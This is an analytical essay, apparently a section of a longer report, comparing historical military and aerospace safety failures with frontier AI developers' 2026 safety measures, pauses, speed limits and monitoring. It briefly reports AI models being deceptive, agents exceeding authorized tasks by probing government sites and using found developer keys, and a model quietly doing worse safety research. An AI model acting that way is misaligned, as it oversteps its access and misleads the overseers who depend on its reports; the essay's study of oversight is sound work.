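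The ships' staffs were learning too. In 1950, off Korea, one carrier group tried to move 64 Panther jets from a departing carrier to an arriving one. Its planners had not allowed for how quickly jets burn fuel. Heavy seas were pitching the decks, but the weather was bad at the airfields ashore, so the pilots had to land on the carriers or run out of fuel. They wrecked a number of the aircraft. Gerald Miller, who was on the staff, remembered the admiral putting his head down on his hands and shaking. The admiral had full authority to stop the transfer, but he would have had to use it before the launch.

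In 1953 Captain James Flatley wrote a highly critical report on the safety of naval flying. The next year the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew, and had well over 50 accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The rate today is normally one or less. Rubel counts almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew lost between 1949 and 1988. These totals include helicopters, trainers and combat losses, but accidents destroyed far more aircraft than combat did. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusader fighters built, 1,106 were in accidents. Rubel writes as if all of those were destroyed, but some may have flown again.

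The Navy's first flight-safety office had only 25 people, while the Air Force, which was also having more accidents, gave its own office 525. Rubel thinks the Navy had little choice but to keep sending jets to sea. That may be true, but the rivalry doesn't explain why the safety office was so small, since a few hundred more staff would not have delayed any interceptors. An organization under pressure can easily treat every risk as forced on it, including risks it could remove with little effort.

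### Why pilots resisted standard procedures

Much of what the Navy needed to know was decades old. Bohn (2013), in *Not Flying by the Book*, a draft paper on military aviation, traces what the paper calls Standard Procedure Flying to 1937, when American military aviators were struggling with increasingly complicated aircraft. They wrote down the exact steps for tasks such as taking off, added checklists for the dangerous moments, and made tables of the right speeds and engine settings. The Navy helped invent this method but did not fully adopt it until the mid-1960s.

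Naval pilots had learned to fly mainly from their instructors' personal advice. They took pride in skill and nerve, and any experienced pilot could move from one propeller aircraft to another without much formal training. Jets were faster and left less room for error, so old habits became dangerous. Rubel says senior pilots often had the most trouble. They had to learn new skills and accept that some of their old ones no longer made them good pilots. In 1961 an article in *Naval Aviation News* was still trying to reassure readers who feared that doing everything in "the one best way" would leave pilots less able to think for themselves in an emergency.

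Bohn concedes that an expert could beat a by-the-book pilot in combat, but combat was a tiny part of flying, even in wartime, and the procedures helped with the rest. They helped new pilots most, but each squadron took its attitudes from its experts, who needed the procedures least. An AI developer's best researchers could likewise be right that they don't need a checklist, and still do harm if everyone else copies them.

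Rivalry also made the Navy slower to learn from the Air Force. After the quarrels of the late 1940s, naval aviators were reluctant to accept that anything the Air Force did was right for them. But Bohn also describes a case where rivalry sped up the same reform. During the Second World War, the leaders of the Army's air force wanted it to become an independent service, and they believed this would not happen if their bombing of Germany failed. So General Curtis LeMay and other commanders forced standard procedures on bomber crews who disliked them. Fighter pilots in the same air force were not in danger of losing their part of the war, and they mostly went on flying as they pleased.

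Procedures made bombing more effective as well as safer, so commanders who wanted to win had a reason to impose them. The Navy's hurry to get jets to sea gave it no similar reason to slow down and retrain pilots. This fits the earlier guess that competition improves safety practices more when their failure hurts the customer.

### What brought the accidents down

Flatley's report led to changes, though they took years. The Navy set up replacement training squadrons, where new pilots learned to fly a particular aircraft before joining the fleet. These squadrons also checked the flying and maintenance of the fleet squadrons based with them. The Navy trained safety officers, improved its accident investigations, and published a magazine that described accidents and near misses. Its leaders also began to challenge the tradition of leaving pilots to themselves.

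According to *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011), the Navy more than halved its rate of major accidents between 1958 and 1963. It was flying some of the most difficult new aircraft in its history at the time, so easier aircraft are unlikely to explain the drop.

Better ships are a more plausible explanation. On the older carriers, the landing area ran straight toward the aircraft parked at the front, so a pilot who missed the arresting cables could crash into the parked aircraft. During the 1950s the Navy gave its carriers angled decks, which let the pilot fly off and try again. Miller blamed the Korean disaster on the size of the ship, the nature of the aircraft and the straight deck, and did not mention missing checklists. But angled decks do little to help a pilot who loses control at high altitude or over land.

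Standard procedures also fit the timing poorly. The Navy's program for them, NATOPS, began only in 1961, and if Bohn is right that it was not fully adopted until the mid-1960s, much of the fall in accidents came before that. The training squadrons and safety officers fit the dates better. The new decks and the new training probably both mattered a good deal, and NATOPS probably helped keep the accident rate falling. Separate figures for landing accidents and all other accidents would help distinguish the causes.

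Engineering limited what training could do. The Navy's accident rate did not fall to the Air Force's level until the late 1980s, when large numbers of F/A-18 Hornets had reached the fleet. Rubel argues that the Hornet was the first aircraft to largely overcome the problems with engines, handling and cockpit design. The Air Force's rate is a hard standard for the Navy to meet, because Air Force pilots don't have to land on moving ships. But the case suggests that good procedures reduce the risks of a dangerous machine without making it safe. By analogy, it is worth monitoring an AI model that tends to exceed its instructions, but monitoring is no substitute for training a model that stays within them.

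### Who can stop a model

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so they presumably had the final word. The shelving is good evidence that the leaders will give up a planned release because of a bad test result, but weaker evidence that safety staff could stop a release the leaders wanted. OpenAI could also bear the loss, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model would be a harder test if no successor were nearly ready and a rival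 had released a better model within the past week.

A release gate comes too late to prevent incidents during training and testing, like those that occurred. OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model while it is working. The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the rules the company published on November 18. Models train without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

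A person still has to order a stop. OpenAI's August rule allowed up to 30 minutes to check a serious alarm, so deciding to stop may take about fifty times as long as stopping. Mythos 5's malicious package took only about an hour to spread. The automatic stop is the better safeguard where the boundary is clear, such as "no internet", but human judgment matters more where a model's behavior is only suspicious.

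OpenAI has also used its authority to stop work on a larger scale. In late September it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and within hours it paused the training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In another, they had found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

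Pausing over such mild incidents is a good sign, since the Navy kept flying through far worse. But a pause still depends on someone noticing a problem and persuading the company that it is serious enough to justify one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes to reverse this by requiring the company to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the nuclear and aviation industries use.

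Under such a rule, a lack of evidence would stop the work. The Navy did the opposite when it put jets into production before it finished testing them. OpenAI admits that a rigorous safety case for AI is still an "aspirational north star", partly because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. Early safety cases may therefore be little more than paperwork, but a written argument still gives an outside assessor or a dissenting employee something definite to criticize.

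### One rule for every team

Anthropic's clearest example of a uniform procedure is its suspension of live internet access for all internal evaluations, announced on October 9, 2026. Its earlier measures mostly applied to hacking exercises, so they would not have covered the model that sent the false murder tip.

When one rule applies to every evaluation, nobody has to judge in advance which tests are dangerous. Anthropic had already misjudged which tests could reach the internet. A uniform rule is also easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a test is connected to the internet without understanding the test.

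The rule has drawbacks similar to those the naval pilots complained about. Customers' AI agents work on the live internet, and a model that has only practiced on an imitation may behave differently there. If so, Anthropic would discover the problem only after release. The suspension makes sense as an emergency measure, but a permanent ban would probably lead Anthropic to miss some failures before release.

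The Navy's experience suggests a compromise, though it is only an analogy. Routine tests could stay offline, and a few could get live access under a written procedure. Someone outside the testing team would approve each exception, because the team that wants it is usually the one in a hurry. The testing team should also have to watch the test as it happens.

The suspension applies only to evaluations, although Anthropic also found unintended actions in its staff's everyday use of Claude. As an internal rule, it also does not bind the outside companies that build tests for Anthropic, and a misunderstanding with one of them caused the first break-ins. The German army dealt with a similar problem by teaching its new tactics in a few central schools. A developer could likewise require its staff and contractors to take the same training before they run a test.

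Naval aviators had a personal incentive to follow procedures, because ignoring one usually risked their own lives. AI researchers lack that incentive, since leaving a test connected to the internet mostly puts strangers at risk. If pilots resisted rules that protected them, AI developers probably need more inspection than the Navy did and can rely less on people understanding why the rules matter.

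### Making time without a winter

Winter weather made large attacks less common on the Western Front, so neither the Germans nor the British and French gave up much by spending the season on training. The German army issued its new defensive doctrine in December 1916 and had until April to teach it.

AI developers have no such season. If a company stops to retrain its staff or rebuild its test environments, its rivals keep working unless they agree to stop too. In the two-lab example, the careful lab did worst of all when its rival cut corners. Developers therefore have to schedule their own pauses, and they would prefer to pause at the same time.

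Amodei made a similar argument in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, models were capable enough that researchers could learn from their misbehavior.

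He proposed a plan with three parts:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need help from governments, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
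3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic had full control over only the first part, and that part creates no time by itself. An evaluator can confirm a slowdown only after the company has slowed down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours in which the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay came out. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

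*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already raised with OpenAI's staff the idea of a joint pause. At the time, demand for Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training could have freed some of that power for customers. The pause may therefore have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it looked, though this doesn't make Altman's safety reasons false.

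The statements and the actions that followed are worth keeping apart:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did it slow any work? |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Leaders of four developers endorse a slower pace | No |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Yes |
| October | OpenAI publishes policy proposals and promises more on pacing | No |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model | Yes |
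| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits for all developers | Not yet |

### Anthropic's six weeks and its 14-day rule

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The stated purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing capabilities and running its models to projects such as alignment.

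The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay, just as an army needs to run schools over the winter, not only rest, to improve its tactics. If the same people had spent the six weeks preparing a better training run, Anthropic would have lost little speed and gained little safety.

Anthropic's chief executive stressed that no incident had caused the delay, saying that the company "undertook it proactively" (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). That is slightly awkward, because a rule change is easier to trust when a definite failure prompted it. But Anthropic had plenty of failures to learn from in 2026, and a company that waits for the next one before it stops will be too late to prevent it.

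Anthropic's six-week delay is short, although Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls it "very substantial". In September he had hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Six weeks is about a third of the time between the new German doctrine and the Battle of Arras, when some German divisions still had not learned the doctrine. The delay will not give Anthropic time to solve alignment, but it may be enough to repair some known faults in its security and training.

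The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The rule is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how long one model takes to help produce a better one. If that takes 90 days, the wait makes it 104 and slows progress by about 13 percent. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, the wait would make it 24 and slow progress by 58 percent. However fast development became, Anthropic could use no more than 26 generations in a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models can go on working during the wait. Still, the rule is sensible because it has little effect now and restrains the process more as it gets faster.

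The rule also gives the company two weeks to find out whether the new model is safe to use, but Anthropic took months to notice its break-ins. Two weeks will help only if its tests and monitoring have become much faster since then.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, rather than falling immediately as a cautious executive might have feared. However, one day's share price is weak evidence, and the delay did not affect any product that customers could already buy.

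### OpenAI's proposed stopping point

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far it surpasses people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, quotes the post's two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

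OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next word or piece of a word. Lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from an essay by Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22. OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training. It reports the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later models as someone choosing among 2.1.

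Pachocki proposes that developers not cross a first limit on this scale until their ability to monitor AI behavior reaches a specific milestone. The measure has some advantages. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and developers can take it before a model has learned to act as an agent, earlier than most dangerous-capability tests.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with two objections, summarized in The Rupture Brief. First, each developer measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not equivalent to 0.76 at another. Second, limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, so almost all of the difference must have come from later training.

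Both objections are good. A common set of test material, held by an outside body, would answer the first. The second also applies to Anthropic, which delayed pretraining but could meanwhile make its existing models more capable with reinforcement learning. Moving reinforcement learning staff to safety work makes this less likely, but outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic spent on each stage to be sure.

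OpenAI has left the hardest part open. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, notes that the proposal doesn't set the threshold or say how a company would pass the check. Downes calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves when safeguards improve can still hold back a company whose safeguards don't, but it is a fair criticism of the text, which can't yet stop anyone because it gives no number for the limit.

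OpenAI's statements are also mixed. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, calls for common measurements and incident reporting, but it also lists "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. An automated researcher could help with alignment, as OpenAI says it wants, but it is also the kind of system that would make self-improvement fast enough to need a speed limit.

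### Does slowing down alone give the lead away?

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. This dilemma, the same one as in the two-lab example, is the main reason both companies want common rules.

Anthropic's chief executive calls his answer a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If this works, a developer that slows down loses time but can gain staff, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. The Navy's aviators, by contrast, were put off by the Air Force's methods because the Air Force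 was a rival.

The method's weakness is that, by his own account, it works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that its safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate. He also thinks a company can set a good example from second place. This seems right, so fear of losing first place is a poor reason to refuse a short delay.

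Rivals abroad are a harder problem. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued on September 12 that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei largely agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any more.

But his limit applies to the leading American company, so a delay at one developer doesn't reduce the country's lead if another is just as far ahead. Even if all of them slowed down, a six-week delay would use up only about an eighth of a one-year lead. Mowshowitz adds that the United States has other ways of holding China back, such as restricting its access to advanced chips, and has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The objection is therefore a strong one against a long pause by democracies alone, but it has little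 force against anything a developer has done so far.

### Do the proposals favor the companies that make them?

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By the end of November both had done some of what he asked, OpenAI by pausing its training and Anthropic by delaying its next model. They may still have selfish motives, but a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have had no reason to slow down first.

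Another reply is that the rules can spare small companies. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should be lighter for young companies that are not working at the frontier. This protects a start-up that builds a medical chatbot more than it protects a company trying to catch up with Anthropic. The rules would begin to apply to that company just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have less revenue than Anthropic to pay for audits and evaluators.

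The proposals differ in whom they help. A speed limit on the most capable models slows the leaders and gives other developers time to catch up, which an incumbent would not normally want. Audits and documentation cost large and small companies roughly the same amount, so they favor large companies. A standard that one company designs around its own measurements, as OpenAI has with perplexity, could favor that company. It would be reasonable to support the speed limit but have a different organization write the tests.

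### What if the White House refuses?

In late September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to keep its lead. That same week he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI. Governments can warn each other about accidents without slowing anything down, but the two positions together leave developers without the government enforcement that most of their plans require. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would have to combine joint action by developers with government intervention.

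Amodei has turned to Congress. The second essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei adds, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. States and courts could then act even if the White House did not, although they are slower than a president and a state can't negotiate with China.

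Until such a law passes, the people who run the companies keep the power to stop. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". METR's staff inside the company can publish their opinion of that progress, but they can't prevent the training run from starting.

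## How organizations under pressure fail to learn

An organization can have tests, critics and the authority to stop work, and still fail to learn. Sometimes the people who made a faulty product judge the complaints about it. Sometimes people pursue a number instead of the goal it stands for, or mistake a run of luck for evidence of safety. An army can master one kind of lesson and never ask a more important question. Some kinds of disaster are so rare that there is almost no warning before the first one. Capable organizations have failed in all five ways, and AI developers could too, though none of the parallels is exact.

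### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had designed the torpedo and tested it at its station in Newport, Rhode Island. The bureau also decided whether submarine captains' complaints about the torpedo were valid.

The submarine crews had good reason to complain about the Mark 14 torpedo. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that submarines defending the Philippines fired at least 96 of them in 45 attacks in the first weeks of the war and sank three ships. In late January 1942 the bureau sent an expert to Pearl Harbor. A staff officer there recalled that the expert found nothing wrong with the crews' procedures, and that during a drill the expert himself set part of a torpedo's steering gear backwards, a mistake the officer caught. The expert's report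 still blamed the crews. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy also removed several captains from command for poor results, some of them perhaps unfairly.

On June 20, 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in western Australia, hung a fishing net in a bay and ordered a crew to fire Mark 14 torpedoes through it. The holes showed that the torpedoes were running about 11 feet too deep. Submarines had already fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat before this first net test. Lockwood had not asked the bureau's permission, which the Naval Submarine League describes as a risk to his career. The bureau disputed the result, so he repeated the test, and on August 1 the bureau admitted an error of 10 feet.

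Newport had missed the fault because its measuring instrument shared it. Engineers checked a torpedo's depth with a recorder that sensed water pressure, but the pressure where the recorder sat differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. The torpedo's depth control had a similar problem, so the two agreed and both were wrong. The engineers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, but when the nets showed a different depth from the recorder, they trusted the recorder. This account comes from *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own history. The chapter adds that in 1938, practice torpedoes off California came up covered in mud from the sea floor, and the bureau's representative blamed mainly poor maintenance and rough handling.

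Fixing one fault exposed the next:

| Fault | What hid it | What exposed it | When the fleet dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | A depth recorder with the same error | Net tests in June 1942 | From August 1942, by setting it shallower |
| The magnetic exploder, which should fire beneath a ship, fired too early | Torpedoes ran too deep to set it off | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | June 1943, but early 1944 in Australia |
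| The firing pin jammed when the torpedo hit squarely | The early explosions | Tests against cliffs and steel plates in August 1943 | From September 30, 1943 |

The jamming pin was the most perverse fault because it made a perfect shot the most likely to fail. On July 24, 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The first two salvos crippled the tanker, but the later torpedoes hit it without exploding. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor as evidence. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, began new tests. His staff dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed to go off.

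The bureau's history blames "misplaced confidence in its own past work" and denies any attempt to hide mistakes. This explanation is convenient, but the evidence that reached the bureau was confusing. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor itself reported only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Some captains made the evidence worse when, according to Cox, they switched off the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using extra torpedoes. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that the submarines claimed 211 ships sunk in 1942, while Japanese records later showed 109. Users who stop trusting the people who judge their complaints may hide what they do, which leaves everyone without good data.

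Admiral Ralph Christie had led the development of the magnetic exploder as a young officer. He later commanded the submarines in Australia, which were outside the Pacific Fleet, and kept the exploder in use for months after that fleet had switched it off. He knew it worked badly, but he feared that the Navy would otherwise abandon the idea for the rest of the war. He may have been right, but his crews had to fight with a faulty exploder.

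Frontier developers also write, run and grade most of the tests of their own models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the safety analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and managers at the agency had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

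Newport's depth recorder had the same flaw as the torpedoes it was used to test. By inference from torpedoes to AI, a developer that uses one of its models to check another may miss a flaw that both share, since similar training produced them. A complication specific to AI is that models now do part of the safety research, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of them had done worse work on it without disclosing this.

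Lockwood bypassed the bureau by using a test the bureau did not control. Barkett and colleagues similarly want AI evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation and don't depend on the developer for money. METR was willing to criticize Anthropic's risk report, but it still needs the company's consent for access.

The comparison is weakest on the net test. A torpedo leaves a hole in the net at a depth anyone can measure, and a few such holes nearly settled the argument. Nobody has an equally simple test of how a model will behave in a new situation, so an outside evaluator could be right that a model is dangerous and still be unable to prove it.

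### Counting bodies and hamlets

In Vietnam the United States could seldom measure progress by the cities it captured, so it counted other things. American advisers, for example, began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes how the patrols then went where boats were most crowded rather than where they were most likely to find the enemy. The number of searches had been a reasonable sign of effort until the patrols came under pressure to raise it.

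The body count worked in much the same way, with worse consequences. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and MACV, the American headquarters in Vietnam, pressed its units to report high numbers. Officers who reported low numbers hurt their chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces against Iraq, remembered superiors telling him to make up a number after a battle, so he would say 250. Other officers counted dead civilians as soldiers. MACV then added 28, and later 35, losses for every 100 reported dead, to allow for men who died of their wounds or became permanently disabled.

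Estimates of the enemy's strength were also under pressure. By May 1967, MACV's intelligence chief had evidence that the official figures were too low and proposed roughly doubling one category and raising others by more than half. General William Westmoreland, who worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. That October, MACV left two categories out of the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852 even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen.

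When the Tet Offensive began on January 31, 1968, the records of MACV, the US military command in Vietnam, showed 55,744 North Vietnamese regular troops in the South. By July, MACV admitted that the true figure for January had been 93,501, so it had missed about two in five. *The War in Numbers* concludes that better figures might have made commanders take warnings of an offensive more seriously.

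The Hamlet Evaluation System, begun in 1967, was an attempt to measure something closer to the goal. It graded nearly 12,000 hamlets from A (secure and well governed) to E, with a separate category for those the enemy controlled outright. But officers whose careers depended on progress could influence the grades, and the South Vietnamese government's lists sometimes omitted hamlets it had lost.

The share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40 percent in January 1967 to 45 percent a year later, on the eve of Tet. It fell back to 40 percent by May 1968, then rose to 81 percent by January 1970. But fewer than 4 percent of hamlets had an A by then, because official policy prioritized light control of many hamlets over firm control of a few. That policy may have made military sense, but it is also the one someone would choose to raise the percentage quickly.

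The total for enemy losses may have been about right, because the Americans never saw the bodies of many soldiers killed by bombing, shelling or disease, and these deaths roughly balanced the invented ones. But a commander can't learn which units or methods are working from a total that is right only because two large errors happened to cancel out.

Collecting more measures does not by itself help an organization learn. According to War on the Rocks, MACV, the US command in Vietnam, had dozens of reporting systems, and military leaders cared about far more than the body count. Computers in Saigon ran day and night, producing a mass of data that nobody knew how to interpret without a clearer strategy. A later study by Ben Connable of RAND, which Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes, also criticized military assessments for relying too much on aggregated numbers.

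In a well-known case, an AI health care model used the cost of patients' past treatment to estimate how ill they were and pick out those who needed extra care. American hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model's developers had worried about bias but still did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

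For frontier developers, the nearest counterpart is a safety test that models have outgrown. The harm depends on what the test measures. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is alarming, so an outgrown test of this kind makes developers more cautious. This happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, which could no longer show that the risk was low. It is much worse to outgrow a test of good behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. People are still reassured by the score once every new model gets 99 percent, even though the remaining danger may lie in something the test doesn't cover.

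Limits on a measured quantity can also cause problems. Jared Kaplan in effect raised the fishing-boat problem when he objected that developers could stay within OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity and still gain dangerous capabilities through reinforcement learning.

The parallel with Vietnam may be too harsh on Anthropic. MACV's leaders suppressed higher estimates because they feared the reaction, while Anthropic announced that its own tests had become uninformative. For most organizations, admitting this is the hardest part of learning. But the company then used the tests' weakness as one reason to rewrite its safety framework, so outsiders should check that better tests follow.

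### Twenty-four safe launches

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the below-freezing temperatures in the forecast would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

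NASA had known about problems with the shuttle's O-ring seals for years before the Challenger accident. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how hot gas got past the first seal on several earlier flights and a second seal held each time. Engineers studied the damage, thought they understood it and carried on. NASA then waived its requirements and officially accepted some erosion of the seals.

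The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. It does not require bad intent. The managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, and each approval followed the proper procedures. But by 1986 engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, as they once had.

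The shuttle's past flights were weak evidence that it was safe. *Challenger*'s last flight was the program's 21st operational flight, after four test flights, according to Ethics Unwrapped, so 24 launches had gone safely before it. If every launch had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still have been 38 percent (0.96^24). Even at a 12 percent risk, the chance would have been almost one in twenty. The record was good evidence that the risk was below one in four, but poor evidence that it was as low as one in a thousand. The damaged seals were even more worrying, because the design did not allow for any damage.

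Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are in a similar period before a disaster. They look for four mechanisms:

- Production pressure turns safety work into an obstacle, so that people who urge caution have to justify themselves.
- Earlier success gives false assurance. Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, simply because different teams do different jobs and report to different managers.
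- Oversight loses its independence as the overseers come to rely on the companies they oversee.

They also cite a review of 33 studies in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, health care and rail industries, which found these dynamics in every one, so NASA was probably not unusual. But their main cases (*Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant) all ended badly, and they concede that such cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends in failure.

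The false assurance is easiest to see when a company carries a safety record over from one product to another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators the 737 MAX's flight-control software had already worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways. A new AI model also differs from the last one and is usually more capable. Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers to produce fresh evidence of safety for every generation and treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof". OpenAI has similarly proposed requiring safety documentation before it continues a training run.

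Normalization is hard to tell from ordinary learning, because in both cases an organization changes its rules in response to experience. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at when the rules change. A company that is learning should change them after it gets new information about safety, and one that is drifting should change them after its competitors act. This is a sensible test, and OpenAI's record on it is mixed. Its competitor clause looks like drift, while its wider monitoring looks like learning.

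Drift is harder to spot in AI development than it was in the shuttle program. Shuttle engineers could take a used O-ring out of a booster and measure the erosion. AI developers often can't tell whether a model's odd behavior is a warning sign, and they have few settled standards to depart from. For example, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and they may have been normalizing deviance or just making mistakes.

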